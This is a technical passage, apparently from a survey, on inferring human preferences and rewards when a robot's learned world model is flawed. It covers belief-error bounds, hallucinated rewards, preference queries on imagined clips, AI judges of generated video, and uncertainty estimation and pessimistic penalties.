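The vase does not meet the condition. If the robot climbs on without another bump, an intact vase stays intact and a broken one stays broken, so the overlap $\kappa_T$ is 0. Since $\kappa_O$ is 0.4, $\alpha=2.8$. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about lasting damage, which is often what people care about most. The error need not grow, though, because a robot that knows how often vases rattle could still correct its belief by listening for longer. Accurate sensors also make the condition harder to meet, although they should make beliefs better. With an almost perfect sensor, $\kappa_O$ is close to 0 and $\kappa_T$ has to be above 0.75. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge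 that the condition can be too strict when a world mixes slowly or is nearly deterministic.

### What more comparisons can and cannot remove

The next link in the chain runs from beliefs to features. The robot describes a clip by adding up the features it expects at each step, such as the probability that the vase is broken. If no feature vector is longer than $B$, clips last $H$ steps and the average belief error is $\varepsilon$, the difference in features between two clips is off by at most $4HB\varepsilon$. The robot then fits the Bradley–Terry model to these slightly wrong features. Leaving out constants, the error in the reward weights is at most

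$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt N}}_{\text{too few comparisons}} + \underbrace{\frac{HB\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt\zeta}}_{\text{wrong beliefs}} + \underbrace{\sqrt\zeta}_{\text{regularisation}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\zeta$ is a constant that keeps the analysis valid when the comparisons reveal little about some feature.

Only the first term shrinks as Alice answers more questions. Zolnouri and Cayci choose $\zeta$ roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which makes the other two terms proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so a belief error 100 times smaller reduces them only tenfold. The first term falls to the level of the other two after on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons. From then on, a better world model improves the guarantee more than further questions do.

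The guarantee is far too loose to use as a tolerance. It requires the belief error to be small in every clip at once, which adds a term that remains even when the model is perfect. With $\alpha=0.88$, 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, this term alone exceeds the largest possible belief error unless each clip lasts more than about 1,450 steps. The theorem also assumes that Alice judges each clip by what an ideal observer would believe from the robot's observations. This assumption fails if she opens the box and looks, because her answers then depend on the vase itself.

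Zolnouri and Cayci tested the links separately, on randomly generated problems with no human participants. In the first experiment, they ran a correct filter and a slightly wrong one on the same observations, in worlds with 20 hidden states. The gap between the two filters' beliefs rose from zero and levelled off within 25 steps. It was larger in worlds with a higher $\alpha$ and grew roughly in proportion to the error in the model.

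In the second experiment, Zolnouri and Cayci estimated the model's parameters from 80,000 recordings that didn't show the hidden states. After twenty rounds, the parameter error had fallen to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for an idealised version with practically unlimited data. They had selected five worlds that comfortably met their conditions, with $\alpha$ close to 0.5, so the result doesn't show how often such learning succeeds.

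The third experiment, on rewards, disturbed the beliefs by a set amount, between 0.05 and 0.30, instead of running a filter. It then fitted rewards to between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. More comparisons reduced the error, and larger disturbances generally increased it. The errors stayed below the theoretical bound, but the bound was too loose for this to be much of a test. At a belief error of 0.05, the bound is about 8 even with unlimited comparisons, while the largest possible error on that scale is about 4. The scale also changes with the belief error, and can count the same mistake up to 2.7 times as heavily at 0.30 as at 0.05. On an ordinary scale, some of the curves for different disturbances crossed, though larger disturbances still tended to produce larger errors.

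### Scoring states that never occur

A robot that imagines clips has a different problem, because a flawed forward model can produce states that don't exist. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple video game, Shooter, in which a ship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10 and a bullseye adds 20, and the explosion looks different for a hit and a bullseye. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below the target, the model produces a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game.

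Data from the real game can't determine the reward for a garbled explosion, because a reward function can be correct for every real state and still assign any value to this one. A person familiar with the game would write a rule that checks for the correct explosions, so the rule would give no reward for a bullseye with garbled explosions.

Talvitie derived a bound that takes such states into account. Run the world and the model side by side from the same state with the same actions. Let $s_t$ be the real state at step $t$ and $z_t$ the model's state. For a deterministic world and actions chosen without looking at the state, the average error in predicted value is at most

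$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,r(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(z_t,a_t)\bigr|.$$

Talvitie calls this the *hallucinated reward error*. It is the difference between the reward for what happened and the reward the robot assigns to what it imagined, with no separate penalty for imagining the wrong state. The usual bound adds the error on real states to a penalty of up to twice the maximum reward for each wrong state. If the robot values the garbled explosion at 20, the new bound includes no error for that step, while the usual one includes the full penalty.

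The bound suggests a remedy. The robot runs the model alongside the real game, pairs each imagined state with the reward that the game paid at that moment, and trains the reward model on these pairs. Talvitie tested this in three versions of Shooter, with 50 trials each, against the handwritten rule and a reward model trained only on real states:

| Version of the game | Handwritten rule | Trained on real states | Trained on the model's states |
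|---|---|---|---|
| Model can predict every pixel | slightly below a perfect model | better than the rule | about as good as a perfect model |
| Bullseyes move in a way the model can't follow | worst of the three | better | best |
| Patch too small to draw explosions | fails | poor | about as good as a perfect model |

These results are for a dynamics model that also learned from its own outputs. With ordinary training, the dynamics model failed in the second and third versions. Training the reward on imagined states still helped in both, and in the second version the agent then performed better than random play.

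This is strong evidence, within one small game, that a reward model has to suit the world model it works with. But the remedy has drawbacks as a way to find out what someone wants. The learned reward now assigns a value of 20 to a smudge, which is useful only for planning with this world model and may be wrong as soon as anyone retrains that model. The method also needs the true reward at every step of a real run, and Alice would have to supply those judgements herself.

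Errors in the reward do less harm when they are random. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that zero-mean noise does not bias the direction of training and adds only variance, which more rollouts reduce. A garbled explosion is a systematic error because the model generates it the same way every time.

### Asking people about imagined clips

Researchers often deliberately have people judge imagined clips, so that they can learn preferences about dangerous events, such as car crashes, without causing them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses a learned forward model to compose scenes for a person to label. Some are scenes that the current reward model scores highest, so that the person can catch errors in the reward model before any robot acts on them. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Preference-Based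 Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* that a learned model greatly reduced the number of real trials needed to learn from comparisons.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the quality of the model affects the number of questions. The world model costs the robot some performance, $\epsilon_T$, even if it knows the reward exactly. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible performance, their method needs a number of comparisons proportional to

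$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2}.$$

Suppose the target is to score within 20 points of the best. If the model's errors lower the score by 15 points, the guarantee requires four times as many comparisons as it would if they lowered it by 10. If they lower it by 20, no number of comparisons is enough for the guarantee to hold.

Imagined clips can still be more informative than recorded ones, because the robot can choose to show behaviour that might be best. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Pace and colleagues' method came within 20 points of the best score, on a 100-point scale, after 225 comparisons of imagined clips. The best method restricted to recorded clips needed 642. A method that could test its policies in the true simulation needed only 75, which gives some idea of how many extra comparisons the learned model's errors made necessary.

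*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with real users and deliberately degraded world models. A person drove for about five minutes in a simulator learned from 600 recorded drives of a racing game, then compared 500 pairs of clips from those imagined drives. The car planned its route using the same simulator and the reward inferred from these comparisons. The researchers then repeated the procedure with simulators learned from far fewer drives. With 25 drives, the simulator could barely render a bend, yet the car drove only somewhat worse. Its performance fell least when people had also marked which clips were unsafe. With 10 drives, the car could hardly drive at all.

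Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute the good result with 25 drives to the reward model having learned to stay on the road and avoid grass, which doesn't require the simulator to draw every bend. They attribute the failure with 10 drives to planning. Both explanations are plausible, but the same simulator produced the clips and planned the driving, so the experiment can't show whether its errors damaged the reward model, the plans or both. The reward model had also learned something narrower than "stay on the road". The car still drove adequately when the researchers recoloured either the grass or the road, but did much worse when they recoloured both, probably because the reward model relied on grey and green.

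In this design, people judge what the simulator shows, whereas Talvitie's remedy uses the reward for what really happened. The difference matters when the simulator shows something impossible. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two imagined routes through a maze with the same start and goal. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. Someone asked which route does the task better may well choose the shorter one, and the robot will then learn that such routes are good. Someone asked which is more realistic will reject the route through the wall.

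Their method therefore asks about realism and uses the answers to repair the world model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the total reward of a clip with the log-probability that the world model gives it:

$$R(\text{clip}) \;\to\; \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Learning a model from scratch in this way takes about a million answers to reach the accuracy that a thousand observed transitions provide. Repairing an existing model takes far fewer. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 answers concentrated where the model was least certain raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Questions spread evenly over the maze raised it to 93.2%. In the tests of learning from scratch, a program that knew the true dynamics gave the answers, so it remains unclear how reliably people would spot a model's errors. They would probably notice a robot walking through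 a wall, but a vase surviving a fall that should have broken it is much harder to notice.

### Automatic judges of imagined video

In recent robotics research, the judge is often another AI model. The robot's controller practises inside a learned video model, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, decides whether the imagined robot has carried out its instruction. *WorldGym* (2025) uses GPT-4o as the judge. *World-Gymnast* (2026) does too, and adds a warning to the prompt that the video may contain artefacts. These systems are given the instruction, so they don't infer anyone's goals. But they apply a reward model to imagined states on a large scale, and several groups have reported the effects of errors in those states.

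The most commonly reported error is a predicted success that never happened. In *WoVR* (2026), small errors early in a long rollout grew until the video showed the robot succeeding at a task it had failed in reality. Starting some rollouts close to the critical moment, particularly where the controller had recently failed, gave the errors less time to grow, and the model then showed the failure correctly. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) checks each rollout that the judge labels a success by generating the video again from different random noise, and discards the rollout if the judge labels the second version a failure.

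The judges also make mistakes, mostly by scoring too leniently. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that GPT-4o scored rollouts more leniently than people did. It detected some failures of the world model, but it also awarded success or near-success to videos in which the scene had hardly changed. In a check on 40 hand-labelled trajectories, *VLAW* (2026) reduced such false positives by counting a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. A lenient judge alone can ruin training. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward kept rising although the robot never succeeded.

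A false success that starts out rare can become common and do harm, because training makes the controller repeat whatever scores well. In a text adventure described in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent exploring an imagined closet decided to dance. The world model returned a message that dancing was impossible there but still awarded ten points, so the agent tried singing next. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that, for the same reason, a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed controller seeks out. It describes a system called World-VLA-Loop that further trains the world model on the updated controller's rollouts.

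Predicted rewards can be inaccurate even when no controller is exploiting them. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of simulated driving, replayed the actions from 512 recorded trajectories inside a learned model and compared the predicted rewards with the recorded ones at each step. The error grew with rollout length. The model predicted ordinary, near-zero rewards well, and most of the discrepancies were among the rare negative rewards. An agent that learned a person's dislikes from such rollouts would therefore have the least reliable evidence about the outcomes that person most wants to avoid.

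## Estimating a world model's uncertainty

A robot that knew which of its predictions were unreliable could give them less weight when working out what Alice wants. But it can't check a prediction about a route she never takes, so it needs some other sign of error. Most methods try to estimate *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from too little data, separately from *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is randomness in the world. A die roll stays unpredictable however many rolls the robot has seen, but the robot can learn what an unfamiliar light switch does once someone presses it.

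### Ensembles

A common sign of epistemic uncertainty is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same task. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used an ensemble of five neural networks to control simulated robots:

1. Take the $N$ transitions recorded so far. For each network, draw $N$ of them at random with replacement, so that every network trains on a slightly different dataset in which some transitions appear twice and others are missing.
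2. Train each network to predict a normal distribution over next states, choosing the mean and variance that make the recorded next states as probable as possible.
3. To test a plan, make 20 copies of the current state and assign each copy to a network. The network draws the copy's next state from its predicted distribution, and this repeats until the end of the plan.
4. Average the reward over the 20 copies, carry out the first action of the best plan, and plan again.

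Where data are plentiful, the five networks learn nearly the same thing. Where data are scarce, it matters which few examples each network happened to receive, and their predictions diverge. If member $b$ predicts a mean of $\mu_b$ and a variance of $\sigma_b^2$, the total variance of the ensemble's prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_b \sigma_b^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac1B\sum_b(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

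Suppose the robot wants to predict how many millimetres a bump will move a vase. It has watched hundreds of bumps against the hall table but hardly any against the bookshelf:

| Place | Means predicted by the five members | Standard deviation each predicts | Noise | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall table | 49, 50, 50, 50, 51 | 6 | 36 | 0.4 | 36.4 |
| Bookshelf | 42, 46, 50, 54, 58 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 36 |

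The total uncertainty is almost equal at the hall table and the bookshelf, but the two cases call for different responses. Bumps against the hall table really do have varying outcomes, so more data would barely reduce the uncertainty. At the bookshelf, each member gives a fairly high probability to a different outcome, and observing more bumps there would probably resolve their disagreement.

Averaging the members hides this. Suppose five members estimate the risk of falling off Alice's bridge at 2%, 5%, 20%, 30% and 43%. The average, 20%, is right and gives the correct cost of 10, but the individual estimates imply costs of about 190, 70, 10, 3 and −1. A robot that used only the average would get the right cost by luck and have no indication of how uncertain it was.

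On the simulated HalfCheetah, Chua and colleagues' method needed an eighth as much data as one leading model-free algorithm and 1/125 as much as another. Ensembles of networks that predict noise did best on every task except balancing a pole, and a single network with no estimate of uncertainty did worst. This is good evidence that representing uncertainty helps a planner, but it doesn't show that the amount the networks disagree matches the size of their error.

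### Calibration

Disagreement may show which of two predictions is less reliable, but not how often either will be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if events it assigns a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes calibration from *sharpness*, which is how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but not sharp.

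To measure calibration for a single step, take transitions that played no part in training. For each of several levels $p_j$, find the value below which the model expects the outcome to fall with probability $p_j$, and count the share $\hat p_j$ of outcomes that really fell below it. The calibration loss is

$$\sum_j (\hat p_j - p_j)^2.$$

Suppose 25% of outcomes fall below the model's 10% mark, 50% below its 50% mark and 75% below its 90% mark. The range between the 10% and 90% marks should contain 80% of outcomes but contains only 50%, so the model is overconfident. Its loss is $0.15^2 + 0 + 0.15^2 = 0.045$.

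Malik and colleagues correct such a model without retraining it. They hold back part of the data and use it to fit a function from the model's predicted probabilities to the observed frequencies, which here would turn 10% into 25% and 90% into 75%. They then apply this function to every later prediction. Adding this recalibration to Chua and colleagues' ensemble halved the data it needed on HalfCheetah, and the recalibrated ensemble did at least as well as the original on two other simulated tasks.

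They also tested it on a program that had to order perishable goods, using real sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Recalibrating the demand forecast cut the total of wasted units and unmet orders from 20,506 to 16,793. The uncalibrated program had been ordering too little, so recalibration raised waste from 3,148 units to 7,466 but cut unmet orders from 17,358 to 9,327.

Malik and colleagues point out that an uncalibrated model can still plan well if it ranks the actions correctly. Goal inference is more sensitive to calibration errors. A robot that estimated the bridge's risk at 15% instead of 20% would still rank the road above the bridge for someone with Alice's true preferences, but it would infer a cost of 17 instead of 10 from her choices.

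Their method calibrates each step separately, which doesn't calibrate a whole rollout. If the predicted range at each of ten steps contains the true value 90% of the time, all ten ranges do so together only 35% of the time when misses are independent, and 90% of the time when misses always coincide. The direct way to measure calibration over a rollout is to run the model from the starting points of many recorded trajectories and count how many of those trajectories stay inside the predicted ranges throughout.

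### Conformal prediction for whole rollouts

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to draw a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose the robot has 99 transitions that it didn't train on. It measures the distance between prediction and outcome for each, sorts the distances, and takes the 90th smallest as a radius. A ball of that radius around its next prediction has at least a 90% chance of containing the real outcome, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking and so has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a bad model gets a large ball.

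It assumes that the old and new examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The steps of a single walk are not exchangeable, because each position depends on the one before and errors grow along a rollout. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) therefore requires exchangeability only between whole trajectories. The robot can score each of 99 recorded walks by the model's largest prediction error at any step. The 90th smallest score is then the radius of a tube around the predicted path that contains the entire next walk with 90% probability. The model must not have been trained on any of the recorded walks, since its errors on training data are not representative of its errors on new walks.

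A tube of constant width is usually wider than necessary at early steps, where predictions tend to be more accurate. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) weights the errors at different steps before taking the largest, which gives tighter regions with the same guarantee. A cruder method is to require higher coverage at each step, such as 99% at each of ten steps to get 90% overall. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) uses this adjustment for filters that estimate a hidden state, a task like guessing whether the vase in the box is broken.

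The bound on compounding error from the analysis of forward models can be made probabilistic. The original bound needs the largest one-step error $e$ over all states, which nobody can measure. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) replaces it with a radius $q$ that a single one-step error exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. With $q$ in place of $e$, the bound holds at every step up to $k$ with probability at least $1-k\alpha$. In the earlier example with $L = 1.2$, if a one-step error exceeds one centimetre with probability at most 1%, the error at step ten stays within 26 centimetres with probability at least 90%. The guaranteed probability falls to 70% by step thirty and to zero by step one hundred. The guarantee also requires that the system has settled into a steady routine and that the calibration data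 are drawn independently from that routine.

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) handles changing conditions by dropping the exchangeability assumption and adjusting the prediction region as errors come in. Its guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a robot could meet a 90% target over a year and still be wrong on every icy day.

All of these guarantees are weak just where goal inference needs them. If Alice's habits don't change, recordings of her walks are exchangeable with her next walk, but not with a walk through the vase. A 90% tube can also fail every time she goes near the vase, if she does so on fewer than a tenth of her walks.

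### Stopping a rollout in time

A robot can also end a rollout when the model becomes too uncertain, instead of drawing a region around the rollout. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* does this with an algorithm called MACURA. It compares the distributions that each pair of ensemble members predicts, averages the differences, and ends the rollout when this average disagreement passes a threshold. MACURA updates the threshold during training. It takes the 95th percentile of the disagreement among first predictions from real states, averages it over all rounds so far, and multiplies the result by a constant. MACURA also caps rollouts at ten steps, because small errors can add up even if every step passes the test.

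In simulation, MACURA mostly learned faster than the version of model-based policy optimization with fixed rollout lengths, but the result depended heavily on the measure of uncertainty. Learning diverged with a measure that compares a single ensemble member with the rest. An overly strict uncertainty threshold also made learning unstable, probably because the robot then practised on too narrow a range of situations.

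The ten-step cap is a crude way to limit accumulated error. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a running total of estimated error, in a method called Infoprop. Ordinary ensemble rollouts draw each step from a random member, so they treat disagreement between members as randomness in the world, and the simulated futures spread too widely. Infoprop combines the members into one estimate of the world's own randomness and treats the remaining variation as corruption. It adds up the corruption at each step and stops the rollout if either a single step or the total is too high. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution. On a simulated humanoid, learning was unstable, which the paper attributes mainly to the part of the system that learns long-run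 values.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports a hardware test in which a small robot that balances on a wheel learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly beat a conventional controller. Evidence from outside simulation is rare, but this test concerned control and did not involve inferring anyone's goals.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, used a similar rule to train the world model itself. Their data were about six million simulated transitions of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The model had five prediction heads on a shared network and trained on its own rollouts, which stopped once the heads disagreed too much. The limit was the typical disagreement two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up phase. As the model improved, the rollouts grew from a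 minimum of 4 steps towards a maximum of 32. The table compares its error with that of three models trained on rollouts of fixed length, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1:

| Training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| RWM-U, an earlier method | 0.321 | 0.419 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 |

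The adaptive model matched the accuracy of the 32-step model with 72% fewer rollout steps. Zymla and colleagues drew the robot's predicted pose in one simulated run. The model trained on eight-step rollouts followed the recorded motion for 32 steps, but its predicted pose had collapsed by step 96. The adaptive model's prediction stayed coherent for all 160 steps, with joint angles off by about 5 degrees.

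That picture compares a single run with the baseline that had the shortest training rollouts, so the averages in the table are better evidence. Uncertainty also mattered less than it seems. When the researchers replayed the same sequence of rollout lengths without using the heads, the model was just as accurate. Disagreement had been a convenient way to find a good training schedule, but the experiment did not test whether it could be used to distinguish good rollouts from bad ones after training. Zymla and colleagues say that their threshold does not guarantee coverage and suggest a conformal threshold as an extension.

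They also tried *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off random units in a single network and measures how much its prediction changes. Rollouts never grew beyond the minimum length with 10% or 40% of the units switched off, but they did with 80%. An estimate that depends this much on an arbitrary setting is hard to interpret as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

Stopping a simulation early creates a problem for goal inference, whatever threshold is used. If the robot stops simulating the straight route one step before the vase, it should treat what happens to the vase as unknown. If it instead assigns the missing steps zero value, Alice's detour again looks pointless.

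### Models that predict images

So far, these methods mostly work on compact descriptions of a robot, such as joint angles and speeds. Models that work from camera images usually compress each image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers whose meaning the model learns for itself, and run their rollouts on those numbers. Frauenknecht and colleagues call uncertainty in such models underexplored.

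*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied ensemble disagreement in Dreamer, a widely used family of world models. Disagreement reflected uncertainty about the next step but did not reliably reflect the error that had built up over a long rollout. Rollouts tended to drift towards latent states with plenty of training data, where the members' predictions agreed again although the simulation had moved further from the truth. For example, a robot's simulation of Alice walking through a cellar it had rarely seen might slowly turn into one of her walking through the familiar kitchen. The members' predictions would agree there, so a rule that stops at high disagreement would let the rollout continue.

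Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that disagreement in an ensemble doesn't necessarily capture the model's error. They instead measured how far a new situation lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Straight-line distance between latent states was also unreliable, because similar latent states can represent very different scenes, so they used the length of the shortest path between the states, counting how much the predicted next state changes along the way. Agents that avoided situations far from the data by this measure did better on simulated robot and driving tasks than agents that relied on ensemble disagreement.

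Camera images can also help calibrate a model of physical states. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that predicts normal distributions, and lets the result depend on the camera image as well as the state and action. The method still assumes that transitions are exchangeable.

Repeating a video-generating model's rollout with different random noise can show that a success was luck, but it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that realistic images can also conceal errors in physics and causation.

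### Errors that leave no sign

Disagreement detects only errors that differ between members. Ensemble members usually share an architecture and learn from the same recordings, so they can all be wrong in the same way. If every recording of the bridge comes from a dry summer, all five members may predict a 2% risk in winter, and the robot will confidently infer that Alice dreads the water. Infoprop explicitly assumes that such shared bias is negligible, and MACURA assumes that each member is flexible enough to represent the true dynamics.

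A missing variable can produce the same false agreement among the members of an ensemble. Suppose the planks are dry on half of all days, when the risk of a fall is 2%, and wet on the other half, when it is 38%. The robot's description of the state doesn't include whether the planks are wet. Alice checks them first, so she crosses on 83% of dry days and almost no wet ones, which is 42% of all days. A model trained on walkers who cross equally often on wet and dry days predicts a risk of 20%, while a model trained on Alice's own crossings predicts 2.16%. Each is perfectly calibrated for the crossings it learned from, and more data would only make the members of an ensemble agree more closely. The true cost of a fall to Alice is 10, but from her 42% crossing rate, a robot would infer a cost of 1.7 using the 20% figure and 98 using the 2.16% figure.

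The members can also agree where there are hardly any data. The vase survives in all the robot's recordings because nobody has ever walked into it. Five networks may well extend that pattern to the vase's square and predict, with little noise, that the vase would survive even if someone walked there. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance a network predicts is arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data, and that this can disrupt planning.

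Finally, the world can change after training. If a plank in the bridge rots but looks the same, the model's predictions and the disagreement don't change until somebody falls. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that physical systems keep changing and that the most important events, such as rare failures, may never appear in a fixed training set. Methods that update their regions online will adjust only after errors have been observed.

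The estimates still have some value. The MACURA paper compared disagreement with the model's true error across the whole range of states of a simulated pendulum, and error was low where disagreement was low. The pendulum's state consists of only two numbers, and no variables are hidden. The case for trusting disagreement is strongest in systems like this one, close to the training data, and much weaker for long rollouts in a latent space.

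### Uncertainty in backward models

MACURA, Infoprop and the methods of Chua and colleagues and Malik and colleagues were all designed for forward models. An engineer could train an ensemble of backward models in the same way, but would have to interpret its predictions differently. Many pasts can lead to the same present, so even a perfect backward model has to predict a wide spread of pasts. The ensemble's members would rightly agree on that spread, so the noise they predict would be a better warning than their disagreement. A stopping rule based only on disagreement would let the rollout continue despite the wide spread.

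Models can also agree because they learned the same bias from their training data. Five backward models trained on the same homes may all produce estimates of Alice's room that are too close to the average of those homes. More recordings of those homes would lower the models' estimated uncertainty without correcting the bias.

Conformal prediction would need recordings of complete histories from people like Alice, so that the robot could run the model backward from the end of each history and compare the result with the recording. The prediction regions might be valid but too wide to be useful in a case like the heated room, where each step back doubles an error.

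A good forward model gives the robot a different way to check an imagined past. The robot can feed a past state and action into the model and see whether it predicts the state that followed. This would rule out a past in which the room never warms even though the heater adds more heat than escapes. But any physically possible history passes, so the robot can't use this check to tell whether Alice heated the room all day or Bob turned the heater up an hour ago.

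## Inferring rewards while allowing for model error

Most methods that allow for model error when inferring rewards borrow an idea from *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns a policy from fixed recordings and can't test actions for itself. A learned model usually predicts outcomes that are too good in some situations, and a policy trained inside it will learn to seek out those situations. The agent can guard against this by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong.

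### The uncertainty penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy in the learned model on the penalised reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the price of that error. Their guarantee needs $u$ to be at least as large as the true error in every state and for every action. If the error is the sum of absolute errors in the predicted probabilities, the theory sets $\lambda$ to $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty then covers the most that a wrong prediction could cost, so no policy looks better in the penalised model than it is in the world. The trained policy earns at least as much as any other policy would, minus twice the total penalty on that other policy.

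With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so the penalty for misplacing 1% of the probability is about 2 per step, twice the largest reward. Yu and colleagues also had no error estimate that provably met their condition. In practice they set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any member of an ensemble predicts for the next state, and chose $\lambda$ by hand.

The penalty still helped. MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the unpenalised method it builds on, on 11 of 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots. The exception was a Hopper dataset that included expert recordings, on which MBPO scored 56 and MOPO scored 24, on a scale where an expert gets about 100. In another test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the agent had to learn to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 14 for MBPO and 2,312 for the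 best recorded run.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this penalty as the generic form for offline learning with a model. Later methods have changed what the penalty measures. One of them, MOBILE, described in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), penalises uncertainty about the value of the next state instead of the state itself. This fits the earlier result that confusing two states of equal value does no harm. According to the 2024 paper, noisy estimates of the penalty cause problems of their own in training.

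Even in ordinary planning, caution can lead an agent to miss rewards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) leaves open whether pessimism always beats optimism in individual problems. A robot may reasonably accept that loss when choosing its own actions, but it is less obvious that it should assume Alice accepts it too.

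### Offline ML-IRL

Zeng and colleagues brought the penalty into reward inference with a method called Offline ML-IRL, where ML stands for maximum likelihood. The robot trains its world model on transitions that anyone may have produced, then infers the reward from a separate set of expert demonstrations. The inference has two levels:

1. The inner level takes the current guess of the reward and finds the policy of a Boltzmann-rational person who lives in the learned model and pays the penalty. Her long-run values are $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$.
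2. The outer level changes the reward to make the demonstrated choices more probable under that policy.

Solving the inner level completely for every guess at the reward would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between single updates to the policy and to the reward. It improves the policy a little, simulates one path in the learned model, and compares that path with one demonstration. It then raises the reward of whatever is more common in the demonstration.

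This maximises only the tractable part of the likelihood and ignores the remainder, which depends on the model's errors in the states and actions that the person visits. The data needed to keep the remainder small therefore grow with the number of states and actions she visits rather than with the size of the whole world. Strictly speaking, that number includes every state and action she can reach, because a Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of taking every available action. The theorem is still useful in practice because it averages the error over her visits, so rare actions have little effect.

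As the bridge example showed, a world model with a small average error can still lead to a very wrong inferred reward. Estimating the risk at 2% instead of 20% gives a mismatch of only about 0.04, averaged over Alice's trips.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with 5,000 expert demonstrations. They trained the world model on recordings from a partly trained controller, on recordings of a controller's training, or on a mixture that included expert behaviour. Behaviour cloning, which simply copies the expert's actions, and ValueDICE, another imitation method, used only the demonstrations:

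| Robot | Offline ML-IRL, partly trained | Offline ML-IRL, training record | Offline ML-IRL, with expert | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL clearly outperformed the other methods on HalfCheetah and Walker but not on Hopper, where it scored lower than both imitation methods when using the first dataset. Its scores rose as the recordings covered more of what the expert did, as the theory predicts.

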